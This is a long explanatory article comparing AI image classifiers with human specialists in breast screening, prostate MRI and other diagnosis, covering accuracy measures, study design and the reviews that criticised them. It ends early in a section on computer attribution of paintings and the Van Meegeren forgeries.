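# Where AI Systems Outperform Human Experts in Perception and Diagnosis, and What That Implies for Their Use

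## What it means for a machine to outperform an expert

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs derive their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have compared these programs with trained specialists on tasks of perception and diagnosis, such as finding cancer on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), identifying a disease from a written case history, and judging whether a painting is by the artist it is attributed to. On some of these tasks, the programs now score as well as the specialists, or better. Mammograms have been studied the most, and the results for paintings are contested.

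A 55-year-old woman without symptoms has a routine mammogram in Sweden. Two radiologists examine her images separately, and if either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss whether to recall her for further tests. A program gives the same images a score of 62 out of 100. In another case, an auction house has an unsigned portrait. One scholar attributes it to a famous painter and another to a pupil, while a program estimates an 85% probability that the famous painter made it.

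Suppose that both programs beat specialists in a published test. The clinic might then consider doing without one or both of its radiologists, and the auction house might consider printing the painter's name in its catalogue. Whether they can depends on which specialists the programs beat, on what sort of cases, and on how the testers knew the right answers. The two cases differ on the last point, since a biopsy can show whether a mammogram was read correctly, and nothing comparable exists for most disputed portraits.

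### How an image becomes a score

An image classifier is a program that turns an image into a number. Most current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights. Given a mammogram as a grid of brightness values, the network multiplies and sums them, layer after layer, until one number remains, say between 0 and 1.

The weights are random at the start, so the score is meaningless. Developers then feed in images labelled 1 if the woman turned out to have cancer and 0 if she did not. After each batch, a formula turns the gap between score and label into a penalty. A common choice is −log p for an image with cancer and −log(1 − p) for an image without, where p is the score. The penalty for an image with cancer is then about 0.1 if it scores 0.9 and about 2.3 if it scores 0.1. The training program uses calculus to find which way to move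 each weight to lower the penalty, moves every weight slightly that way, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. The network comes to rely on whatever in the training images separates the 1s from the 0s, without anyone describing a tumour to it, and a radiologist may or may not recognise those features. The procedure is the same for paintings, with "by this artist" and "not by this artist" as labels.

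The program outputs a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to act on. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a typical arrangement. The study used Insight MMG, a commercial program from Lunit, to score the four images in each screening examination, two of each breast, from 0 to 100. The highest of the four scores became the score for the whole examination. The cut-off for flagging a woman was 40, which researchers in an earlier study had chosen because it matched the program's specificity to that of the average screening radiologist. They could have made the program more cautious by choosing 20, without retraining it.

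### Sensitivity, specificity and the curve between them

Two figures describe how well a reader, human or program, performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. Neither means much alone, because a program that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

The cut-off sets the program's operating point. Lowering it catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. Radiologists have operating points too, but theirs come from habit rather than an explicit setting. To compare readers without committing to one cut-off, researchers plot sensitivity against the share of healthy women falsely flagged at every possible cut-off, then measure the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen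 woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it, with ties counting half.

AUC summarises performance across all cut-offs, but a clinic has to use one. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, a program working alone had an AUC of 0.80, clearly higher than the radiologists' 0.74. At the cut-off the researchers used, however, its sensitivity was 67.1% against the radiologists' 69.9%, a difference well within chance. Its specificity was higher, at 93.0% against 77.6%. The program would have recalled 7.1% of the women where the radiologists recalled 22.5%, and both found 1.1 cancers per thousand examinations. It is fair to say that the program found as many cancers with about a third of the recalls, but not that it was better at finding cancer. Its advantage may also depend on which radiologists it is compared with. The Swedish screening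 readers in the data of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cleared 98% of healthy women, a higher specificity than the program's, though the comparison is rough because the populations differ.

All of these figures depend on a reference standard, which is whatever a study accepts as the truth, such as a biopsy, years of follow-up or an expert catalogue. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues looked women up in a regional cancer registry, where diagnoses rest on pathology, and counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within two years of the screen, and as healthy otherwise. If a program flags a slow tumour that is not diagnosed until the third year, the flag therefore counts as a false alarm.

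It is harder to show that a program outperforms experts on paintings, because the reference standard is usually a catalogue compiled by scholars. The test counts every disagreement with the catalogue as an error, even when the program is right. It can therefore show that a program reproduces the scholars' judgement, but not that the program's judgement is better.

### Four claims inside one verb

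"Outperforms" can mean that the software is better than an average specialist, the best specialist, or the whole procedure now in place, or that patients do better when it is used. Headlines rarely specify which, and these claims require very different evidence.

The usual claim is that software beats the average specialist. Researchers average the results of a panel of readers and compare the software's result with that average, but this method can understate the readers' skill. Imagine two equally skilled radiologists. One flags freely and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%; the other flags sparingly and has 70% and 95%. Their average is 82.5% on both measures. On the standard bell-curve model of such scores, an equally skilled reader midway between them would get about 86% on both. Software that matched this reader would appear to beat the average radiologist by three or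 four points despite having no more skill than either of the two, because the average of two points on the curve relating sensitivity to specificity lies below the curve.

To claim that a system outperforms the best specialist, researchers need a panel large enough to include someone exceptional and enough cases to distinguish skill from luck. This comparison matters when a hard case could go to such a specialist. For example, if a hospital's alternative to the software is its most experienced breast radiologist, outperforming the average of a panel doesn't show that the software is the better choice.

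A patient's diagnosis usually comes from a procedure rather than a single specialist. In double reading, two readers judge each mammogram, and arbitration or a consensus discussion settles the cases referred under local rules. The readers may also have information that is not in the images. In the Swedish data, the original screening radiologists had each woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues report results at each stage for 379 women with cancer and 379 without. At least one of the two original readers flagged 241 of the women with cancer and 17 of those without. After discussion, 232 women with cancer and 6 without remained flagged. The program alone flagged 261 women with cancer and 15 without.

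The program did better than the pair's raw flags on both measures. Compared with the pair's final decisions after discussion, it found 29 more cancers but raised two and a half times as many false alarms, though the numbers are small. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and a sensible design would probably send the program's flags to the same discussion anyway.

Better patient outcomes are the hardest thing to show. Finding more cancers through screening helps women only if earlier treatment benefits them, and some of the tumours found would never have caused harm. Measuring the effect on deaths takes many years, so researchers often count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds after a screen that readers judged clear. A drop in interval cancers suggests that screening is catching dangerous tumours earlier, but it is only a proxy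 for better patient outcomes.

None of the four claims is by itself an argument for replacing anyone. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of software that detects 95% of the nodules on a lung scan where radiologists detect 90%. He argued that a radiologist would still catch some of the 5% that the software missed, because the two make different mistakes. The benefit of using both depends on how often they miss the same nodules. If their misses are independent, the radiologist finds 90% of the nodules that the software missed, and together they detect 99.5%. If the radiologist misses every nodule that the software misses, together they still detect only 95%, and the radiologist adds nothing but false alarms.

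### What happens when the disease is rare

Sensitivity and specificity describe a reader. A woman with a letter in her hand wants to know something else, namely how likely she is to have cancer given that the reader flagged her. That figure, the positive predictive value, depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people in the group who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

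*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 98.5% for software-supported screening in the Swedish MASAI trial. If 70 of 10,000 women have cancer, a reader with those rates flags 56 of them, along with 1.5% of the other 9,930, or about 149 women. About 27% of the 205 women flagged have cancer.

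If the same reader examines a test set of 10,000 women, half of whom have cancer, it flags 4,000 of the 5,000 with cancer and 75 of the 5,000 without it, so 98% of its alarms are right. Its alarms are more reliable than in the screening group only because cancer is more common in the test set. For the same reason, its all-clears are less reliable. About one in six of the women it clears in the test set has cancer, compared with about one in 700 in the screening group.

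Small drops in specificity that barely affect results in the balanced test set also make alarms much less reliable in screening. If specificity falls from 98.5% to 97%, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 98% to 96% in the test set. In the screening group, false alarms double to about 298 and the share of correct alarms falls from 27% to 16%. Real programmes have ratios of this order and compensate by testing in steps. *Breast cancer screening in women taking hormone replacement therapy needs updating* gives figures from 2017 to 2020 for the Belgian programme. They work out to one cancer for every 200 women screened, of whom 10 have a second mammogram and 4 go on to further examinations such as MRI or biopsy.

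Researchers like balanced sets because a set with seven cancers per thousand would need tens of thousands of images to give a meaningful sensitivity figure. Most earlier studies of mammography software used sets with extra cancers, according to *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*. The arithmetic above can correct for the change in predictive value, but not for the change in how people read the images.

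The central finding of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues is that radiologists' readings in a test can differ from the decisions made in ordinary screening. Their 758 mammograms came from screening between 2010 and 2013, when the original decisions had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Three breast radiologists later read the same images, half of which showed cancer, as a test set without help from software. Their sensitivity was 81% and their specificity 67%. They wrongly recalled 124 of the 379 healthy women, compared with 6 in the original screening. At that rate, a programme screening 10,000 women would recall more than 3,200 healthy ones, too many for any programme to sustain.

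Nobody had told the study radiologists how many cancers to expect. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancers were and unintentionally shifted their operating points. That seems the most likely explanation, but these were not the original radiologists, and they worked without earlier images or patient histories. Those differences may account for part of the gap.

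The program's cut-off was fixed at 40, so it could not drift in this way. It flagged 261 cancers, 57 fewer than the study radiologists, and raised 111 fewer false alarms, so it seems too cautious by that comparison. But the same 261 cancers put it ahead of the flags from real screening, so one set of images can support either conclusion.

### Simple rules against expert judgement

Long before neural networks, people had suggested that a formula might do better than a trained professional, and had discovered that professionals who read images disagree. Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, traces the discovery of this disagreement to American studies of chest X-rays in the late 1940s. The researchers wanted to learn which type of X-ray film was best for finding tuberculosis. They found that the type of film hardly mattered, but that readers disagreed with each other in about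 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in about 20%. This work led to a proposal to have every film read twice, which few clinics adopted at the time.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book reviewing about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical models at forecasting outcomes such as academic success or relapse. Kahneman, known as a critic of expert intuition, and Klein, known as an admirer of it, revisited this literature together in 2009. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reports that the models in Meehl's review were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

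*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that formulas predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does, even when every factor has equal weight and no weights are fitted to data. Dawes's best-known example predicts whether a couple are happy from how often they have sex minus how often they argue. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recounts that all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of 30 happy couples did the opposite, though 42 couples is a small sample.

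Such crude formulas work mostly because they are consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from the 11 scales of a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements to imitate that clinician, then tried both on new cases. The equation was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the clinician's knowledge the same way every time. Kuncel (2013) similarly says that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a decision.

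The size of the advantage is easy to exaggerate. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the studies on human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, mechanical methods were more accurate in 63 of the 136 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. This record supports roughly the claim that mechanical methods are usually as good as clinicians, often better, and cheaper.

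Meehl himself supplied the classic objection. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, because it has no variable for that decisive fact. A radiologist who knows that a scar on the image comes from last year's operation is in the same position.

The objection is logically sound, but its practical value depends on how well people recognise a broken leg. If they also mistake bruises for broken legs, their overrides will cause more errors than they correct. Meehl's own studies are not encouraging, since the clinicians in them had the extra information and still did worse. Overrides are probably worth considering when they rest on a specific, checkable fact, and much less so when the expert just has a feeling about the case.

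Kahneman and Klein explained when an expert's intuition can be trusted. They describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something from memory. It can be skilled only if the environment offers valid cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could identify infants with a developing infection before blood tests turned positive, though at first they could not say how. Long-range political forecasters did no better than newspaper readers. In both cases, the expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Skill also tends to vary between tasks within one profession. Physicians appear both on an older list of occupations with real expertise and on the matching list of those without it, because they are good at some of their tasks and not at others.

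By this test, a screening radiologist is fairly well placed, with one gap. Women who are recalled get a diagnosis before long, but a woman who is wrongly cleared may return with a tumour two years later, perhaps to a different clinic, and the radiologist may never learn of the mistake. A connoisseur of paintings gets even less feedback, because many attributions are tested only against the opinions of other connoisseurs. Connoisseurs may still be skilled, but their confidence is weak evidence of it.

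Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly outperform people when cues are too faint for people to use consistently, or when a task is so predictable that people do worse only through lapses of attention. Mammography screening plausibly fits both descriptions to some degree, since the shadows are faint and readers see many normal images between cancers. Kahneman and Klein also list what an algorithm needs, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and stable conditions. Mammography can meet the first two requirements. Both are hard to meet when attributing paintings, since a painter may have left only a few dozen works of secure authorship.

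These findings may not carry over to image classifiers. In most of the older studies, people had already turned the patient into numbers, and the comparison was between how well experts and formulas combined them. A classifier that starts from the pixels also has to extract the information, which people were thought to be good at. The record since 1954 makes it unsurprising that software can match specialists, but showing that it does so on images requires tests on images, of which there are several kinds.

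| Kind of evidence | What researchers or officials do | Which claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Run software and specialists on old images with known outcomes | Better than an average specialist; than the best, with a large panel; than the procedure, only tentatively and only if the original decisions are on file |
| Written cases | Give software and doctors the same case description | Better than an average specialist, on cases that someone has already written up |
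| Stress tests | Change the images, the hospital or the patient group and watch the score | None of the four; can undermine any of them |
| Experiments on people using the software | Have specialists judge cases with and without it | Whether help from the software improves an average specialist under test conditions |
| Trials in live care | Assign patients at random to the old or the new procedure | Better than the whole procedure; better outcomes, if the trial counts them and runs long enough |
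| Records of routine use | Compare clinics or periods with and without the software | Better than the whole procedure, with doubt over whether the groups were alike |
| Regulators' decisions | Review a maker's evidence and permit a use | None directly; only as strong as the evidence under review |

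## Comparisons with specialists on stored medical images

Most of the evidence that software matches medical specialists comes from old images. Hospitals keep scans for years, so researchers can run a new program on thousands of them without risk to patients, then look up what happened to those patients. The software has done well in these tests for about a decade. It tends to do better against specialists who read the images for the study than against the decisions hospitals made at the time with the patient's records available.

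### How a retrospective comparison works

Researchers first choose the images, either by including everyone scanned in some period, which keeps the disease as rare as it is in practice, or by adding extra patients with the disease so that a few hundred images are enough. They remove any patient whose images were used to train the program, because it can score well on those images without having learned anything that applies to new patients. A stricter test, called external validation, uses only images from hospitals that supplied no training images.

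Next, the researchers establish which patients had the disease. A biopsy settles this for patients who had one, but doctors mostly order biopsies when a scan looks suspicious. The radiologists being tested have therefore influenced which patients' true condition is known, and this can bias the comparison in either direction. Giganti and colleagues, in *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, assumed that men with a clear MRI scan and no biopsy were free of cancer. If a radiologist missed a tumour in one of these men and the program flagged it, the study counted the flag as a false alarm.

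*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (2026) has the opposite problem, because every man in it had a biopsy. Of the 959 men, 86.5% had significant cancer. The radiologists had correctly cleared only 20.9% of the others, and the program cleared 37.2%. The radiologists' figure presumably understates how often they clear healthy men, because many of those they cleared in those years would not have had a biopsy and so are missing from the data.

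The usual remedy is long follow-up. If a patient stays well for three years after a scan, it probably didn't show a dangerous tumour.

The third step is to set the program's cut-off, or operating point, ideally on separate images and before anyone sees the results, since researchers who choose it afterwards can pick the one that makes the program look best. Some studies instead adjust the cut-off until the program's specificity equals the readers' and then compare sensitivities. This is a fair way to compare ability, but a clinic has to choose its cut-off before it knows which of its patients are ill.

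Finally, researchers score the program and the readers on the same cases. Only the cases on which they differ can show which is more accurate. If the program catches 30 cancers that a reader missed, and the reader catches 20 that the program missed, the program may not be better, because a 30–20 split could easily arise by chance. Researchers either recruit a panel to read the images afresh or take the original readers' decisions from the hospital's files, and this choice matters a great deal.

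### The early contests, 2016 to 2020

In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues published a study of retinal photographs that became a model for later work. They trained a network on 128,175 photographs to recognise diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can blind people with diabetes. They reported an AUC of 0.99 on each of two test sets, which contained 9,963 and 1,748 photographs. On the larger set, the network had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1% at one operating point, and 97.5% and 93.4% at another chosen to miss fewer cases. The study took the majority view of at least seven ophthalmologists as the correct diagnosis, so it could show the network outperforming any one of them but not the panel as a whole.

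In 2017, Esteva and colleagues used a firmer standard, diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. They trained a network on 129,450 images of skin disease and compared it with 21 dermatologists on biopsy-proven lesions. Both had to distinguish common skin cancers from harmless growths, and melanomas from moles. They reported AUCs between 0.91 and 0.96 for the network and performance on a par with the dermatologists. The dermatologists saw only photographs, so they couldn't touch the lesion or ask how long it had been there.

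CAMELYON16 was an open contest to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using digitised microscope slides. The organisers had 11 pathologists judge the 129 test slides in about two hours, or less than a minute per slide. They reported an average AUC of 0.81 for these pathologists and 0.994 for the winning program. Another pathologist, who had no time limit and took about 30 hours, scored 0.966. The program's lead was therefore about 0.03 over this pathologist, compared with about 0.18 over the panel. The panel's score has some relevance to practice because pathologists do work under time pressure, but the organisers chose the two-hour limit.

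In 2020, McKinney and colleagues applied the method to mammography, comparing a Google program with the original decisions on file for 25,856 British and 3,097 American women. They reported that the program reduced false alarms by 1.2 percentage points in the British set and 5.7 in the American set, and reduced missed cancers by 2.7 and 9.4 points, respectively. The gains were larger in the United States, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. In a separate test on 500 American cases, the program's AUC was 11.5 points above the average of six radiologists. The program and the radiologists made different kinds of errors. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* shows a small irregular mass that all six radiologists missed and the program caught, and a dense mass that all six caught and the program missed.

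### A larger test in the British screening programme

The fullest study of this type is a successor to McKinney's. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the Google program as part of a research programme called AIMS. Several of them work for Google. They drew 25,000 women aged 50 to 70 from each of five National Health Service (NHS) screening services, and most of these women had attended in 2015 or 2016. After exclusions, 115,973 women remained. The researchers replaced any woman whose images had been used to build the program. They chose an operating point for each service using older images from that service.

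Women in Britain are invited for screening every three years, so Kelly and colleagues followed each woman for 39 months to include her next screen. By then, 2,001 women had been diagnosed with cancer. Of these cancers, 876 were found at the original screen, 336 between screens (interval cancers), and 789 at the next screen.

The program's sensitivity for all 2,001 cancers was 54.1%, or 9.33 cancers detected per 1,000 women. The first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7%, or 7.54 per 1,000. Specificity was 94.3% for the program and 95.2% for the reader.

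These sensitivities are lower than the 80% or 90% common in other studies mostly because of the reference standard. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers that screening had found at the original visit, the program's sensitivity rose to 91.3%. The stricter count also includes tumours that may have been invisible, or not yet there, on the day of the scan, which lowers the measured sensitivity of both the readers and the program.

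The program flagged a quarter of the interval cancers (about 84 women) and a quarter of the cancers found at the next screen (about 198). Earlier treatment might have helped some of these women. But screening had missed all the interval cancers, so almost any flag among them counts as a gain for the program, and these gains have to be weighed against the roughly 76 cancers that screening found and the program missed. A flag also helps only if follow-up tests examine the right place. Among the interval cancers it flagged, the program identified the correct breast in 88% and the tumour itself in 58%.

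### Why beating the first reader is not beating double reading

The British programme uses double reading, and at some services a panel reviews every proposed recall as well as the disagreements between readers. Kelly and colleagues chose in advance to compare the AI with the first reader, because the first reader is a reasonable stand-in for a typical specialist. But a programme deciding whether to change its procedure needs a comparison with the final decision, and the AI's results are less favourable on that comparison.

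| Per 1,000 women | Flagged | Cancers among them | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 55 | 7.5 | 47 |
| Final decision after double reading | 40 | 8.0 | 32 |
| Program alone | 65 | 9.3 | 56 |

Double reading finds slightly more cancers than the first reader and removes about a third of the false alarms. Compared with the first reader, the program alone raises about five more false alarms for each additional cancer it finds. Compared with the final decision from double reading, it raises about 18 more. The program therefore isn't simply better, though some screening programmes might accept the extra false alarms, particularly for invasive cancers, where its advantage remained.

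The program also passed the study's formal test against the final decision, with higher sensitivity and non-inferior specificity. But the rules allowed specificity to fall by up to five percentage points. The first reader wrongly flagged only 4.8% of healthy women, so a program could have doubled that rate and still passed. Kelly and colleagues warn that specificity can hide differences of this kind.

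The exception is the 16,104 women attending for the first time. The program flagged 7.1% of them, against 11.8% for the first reader and 8.5% for the final decision. It also had the highest detection rate, though its lead over the first reader could be due to chance. The likely reason is that these women have no earlier mammograms. At later visits, a human reader can check whether a shadow has changed in three years, while the program uses only the current four images. At a first visit, both have the same images, and the program seems to use them better. Imperial College London's announcement, by O'Hare, lists fewer false positives among the general findings, but this holds only for first visits.

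Kelly and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing the second reader with the program. Human readings before arbitration would fall by 46%, arbitration readings would rise by 60%, and total reading time would fall by 32%. The human and the program together flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that those readers had found. But a flag leads to a recall only if the arbitrators agree with it. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that when 22 readers carried out the arbitration in a companion study, the result was non-inferior to ordinary double reading rather than better.

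### The same program on new images

Kelly and colleagues then connected the program to two of the five services, covering 12 screening sites in London, between November 2023 and February 2024. It scored 9,266 women as their images arrived, typically within 18 minutes, while the first human reading took about two days. Nobody acted on the scores, so the women received ordinary care.

The program flagged far too many women from the start. At one service it would have recalled 11.3% of women, against 3.8% for the first reader, and at the other 12.3% against 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the cut-offs. The program's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, two points above the human reader and just within the researchers' target. At the second it fell only to 10%, more than twice the reader's 4.7%.

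This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or tune a system and the data it processes in use. The researchers had tuned the cut-offs on images from about 2016, and the services had since bought newer mammography machines. The older data already suggested that this could cause problems, because the program flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The human readers had also started recalling a smaller share of women, and the mix of women differed.

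The program's ability to rank women hardly changed. Its AUC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, though the new set had only 73 cancers and three months of follow-up. An AUC can therefore stay high while a fixed cut-off doubles the number of women recalled, and a service that bought the program because of its AUC could not have predicted the increase from that figure.

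Resetting a cut-off is easy when someone is watching the recall rate, but checking that the new setting is right is harder because cancers are rare and the rates in London varied widely from week to week. Kelly and colleagues call for continuous monitoring after installation, and note that even two months of data were not enough to check whether the program performed equally well for different groups of women.

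### Prostate scans

Prostate MRI shows the effect of the comparator more clearly, because one group of researchers compared the same program with both kinds. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, trained a program on 9,207 examinations and held back 1,000 others from the Netherlands and Norway for testing. The program had to find cancers of Gleason grade group 2 or higher, which look aggressive enough under the microscope to matter. Biopsies and at least three years of follow-up established which patients had such cancers.

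Sixty-two radiologists from 20 countries read 400 of the test examinations. The program's AUC was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.86. At the radiologists' average specificity, the program found 6.8% more of the significant cancers than they did, and at their average sensitivity, it raised half as many false alarms. The panel was too large for a few weak readers to explain the result.

Saha and colleagues then compared the program with the hospitals' original readings of all 1,000 examinations. With the program's cut-off set to match the hospitals' sensitivity of 96.1%, its specificity was 68.9%, against 69.0% for the hospitals, so it no longer had a lead. The hospital radiologists had the patient's history and could consult colleagues, and they scored well above the recruited panel, which at its own average setting had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 57.7%. The comparison between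 the hospital radiologists and the panel is rough because their cases overlap only partly, but a gap of that size on both measures is hard to attribute to the cases alone.

It is unclear whether the program passed the formal test against the hospitals. The paper's abstract states that non-inferiority "was not confirmed", but it also gives a lower limit of −0.04 for the difference in specificity, which is within the permitted −0.05 and would usually count as a pass. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* reported a failure, while Saha and colleagues conclude that the program was "comparable" to routine care. Their own hospital, Radboudumc, announced the results under the headline *AI better detects prostate cancer on MRI than radiologists*, which fits only the comparison with the recruited panel.

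A smaller British study supports the same conclusion. Giganti and colleagues compared a commercial program with radiologists supported by a multidisciplinary team, using images from 252 men at six sites. The program's AUC was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.95. The program was judged non-inferior because the study allowed a difference of up to 0.10.

In October 2026 Saha's group published SCARLET-1, a much wider external validation of a successor program. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (Hall, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.86 in 476 men with suspected cancer, 0.89 in a screening group of 1,108 men, and 0.84 in another screening group of 390. The researchers again concluded that the program was comparable to routine readings.

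A stricter cut-off had very different effects in the two screening groups. In the larger one, the program found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but would have led to more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies. In the smaller one, it found about as many significant cancers as the radiologists, with 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. The program's settings were similar in both groups, so its tendency to flag cancer relative to radiologists varied with the population, much as the mammography program's did in London.

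Scan quality may explain some of the variation. *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026), a doctor's summary of the same study, reports an AUC of 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on degraded ones. It also reports that the AUC was below 0.80 at 28% of the 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 32%, while age, ethnicity and similar factors changed it by only 0.02 on average. Yesil considers scan quality the decisive factor, which may be right, but if the 25 sites are those of the external test, they contributed about 80 men each, and AUCs from groups that small vary widely by chance. Radiologists presumably do worse on degraded scans too, but Yesil gives no figures for them. A hospital with old scanners has good reason to test the program on its own images, whether scan quality or chance explains the variation between sites.

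### What the reviewers objected to

Three systematic reviews had already found many problems in this literature. Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that only 14 of the 82 studies they included had compared software and health professionals on the same external images. In those 14 studies, the software and the professionals performed almost equally well, with pooled sensitivities of 87.0% and 86.4% respectively.

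In a 2020 BMJ review, Nagendran and colleagues examined the methods of such studies. According to Healthcare in Europe's *AI outperforming doctors*, they found two eligible randomised trials and 81 other studies. Of the 81, nine were prospective and six took place in a real clinical setting. The typical comparison group had four experts. The reviewers judged 58 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, yet 61 stated that the software was at least comparable to clinicians, and only 31 stated that further prospective studies were needed.

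The most informative results come from Freeman and colleagues' 2021 BMJ review of breast screening, where the setting of the test seemed to determine whether AI programs outperformed radiologists. In five small studies that used readers in a laboratory, all five programs were more accurate than a single radiologist. In three large studies that used the decisions of real screening programmes, 34 of 36 programs were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than double reading.

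The newer studies address much of this criticism. PI-CAI had 62 readers, where four had been typical, and its analysis plan was fixed in advance. Grand Challenge's *Primary Outcomes Published in The Lancet Oncology* describes a system that lets outside researchers test their own programs on PI-CAI's hidden cases, which partly addresses the complaint about closed data. Giganti and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 14 of 17 prostate studies had used a single site and a single scanner manufacturer, whereas SCARLET-1's external test covered 20 cities in 12 countries. AIMS used real screening decisions, a realistic share of cancers and 39 months of follow-up. Its program still had higher sensitivity than a single reader, so Freeman's finding on that point no longer describes the best programs.

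Other criticisms remain valid. The AIMS researchers included the program's developers, and outsiders must apply to a committee to see the images. The main comparisons in AIMS, PI-CAI and SCARLET-1 were all retrospective, and the only part that ran in real time did not affect anyone's care.

### What old images leave open

Recruited readers know that they are in a test and that a false alarm will harm nobody. This may be another reason the radiologists in the Swedish test by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues flagged so freely. If readers only become quicker to flag, they move along their own ROC curve. This shift distorts a comparison of sensitivity and specificity at one setting, but a comparison of AUCs can still be valid. Neither method makes up for the missing patient history and earlier images, which a radiologist at work would open.

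Test sets can contain a much higher share of cancers than all but a few hospitals will ever see outside a study. The ASCO Post reports that a program reading CT scans of the pancreas had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for radiologists, but 37% of the patients whose scans the radiologists read had pancreatic cancer.

When a high share of the women in a study develop cancer, early detection can look closer to practical use than it is. RSNA's *AI Could Provide 'Early Alert' for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026) describes a Swedish study of three commercial programs on the stored mammograms of 31,394 women, 38.5% of whom developed cancer. With specificity set at 90%, the programs flagged up to 19.7% of the future patients six years before diagnosis. Flagging women at random would have caught 10% at that setting. If 100 of 10,000 women were going to be diagnosed in six years, the best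 program would flag about 20 of them, along with 990 of the others. The signal is real, but too weak for a clinic to use as grounds for recalling women.

Comparing a program with the decisions on file avoids the artificial conditions of a reading test, because those readers had the usual records and their decisions affected real patients. But there are still no biopsies for women whose 2016 images only the program flagged. Nobody examined them further, so nobody knows whether an extra test would have found a tumour that year or whether treating it then would have helped. A trial can show whether the extra test finds a tumour. EMJ's *AI vs Radiologists in Prostate MRI Cancer Detection* explains that in PARADIGM, an international trial of prostate MRI led by University College London, doctors will biopsy any lesion that either the radiologist or the program flags as suspicious. HospiMedica's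 *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026) reported the trial's launch in June 2026.

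## Attributing paintings by computer

Few disputed paintings allow a decisive test, so specialists weigh several kinds of incomplete evidence. A connoisseur, someone who has spent years looking at one painter's work, compares the picture with paintings that scholars already accept. Historians trace its provenance, the chain of owners back to the studio. Conservation scientists study the pigments, the canvas or panel, and whatever X-rays and infrared light show beneath the surface.

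Materials analysis is best at ruling out an attribution. A pigment first sold in 1935 shows that someone worked on the picture in 1935 or later, though it may only have been a restorer. A pigment from the right century is consistent with the master, his pupils, or a careful forger who bought old materials. Provenance records often have a gap of a century or more. Deciding whether the master himself painted a picture from his workshop therefore depends mostly on a connoisseur's visual judgment.

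### How good eyes have failed

In 1937 Abraham Bredius, one of the most respected authorities on Dutch painting, examined a newly surfaced *Supper at Emmaus* and announced in *The Burlington Magazine* that it was a masterpiece by Vermeer. The Boijmans Museum in Rotterdam acquired it soon afterwards. Han van Meegeren, a Dutch artist, had painted it, mixing his pigments with a synthetic resin and baking the canvas to make the paint seem centuries old. He confessed in 1945, after the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling another of his "Vermeers" to Hermann Göring. Scholars had already suspected that the young Vermeer painted religious scenes in an Italian manner, and Van Meegeren supplied an example. Once they had accepted the painting, it became a standard of comparison that made his later fakes look more plausible.

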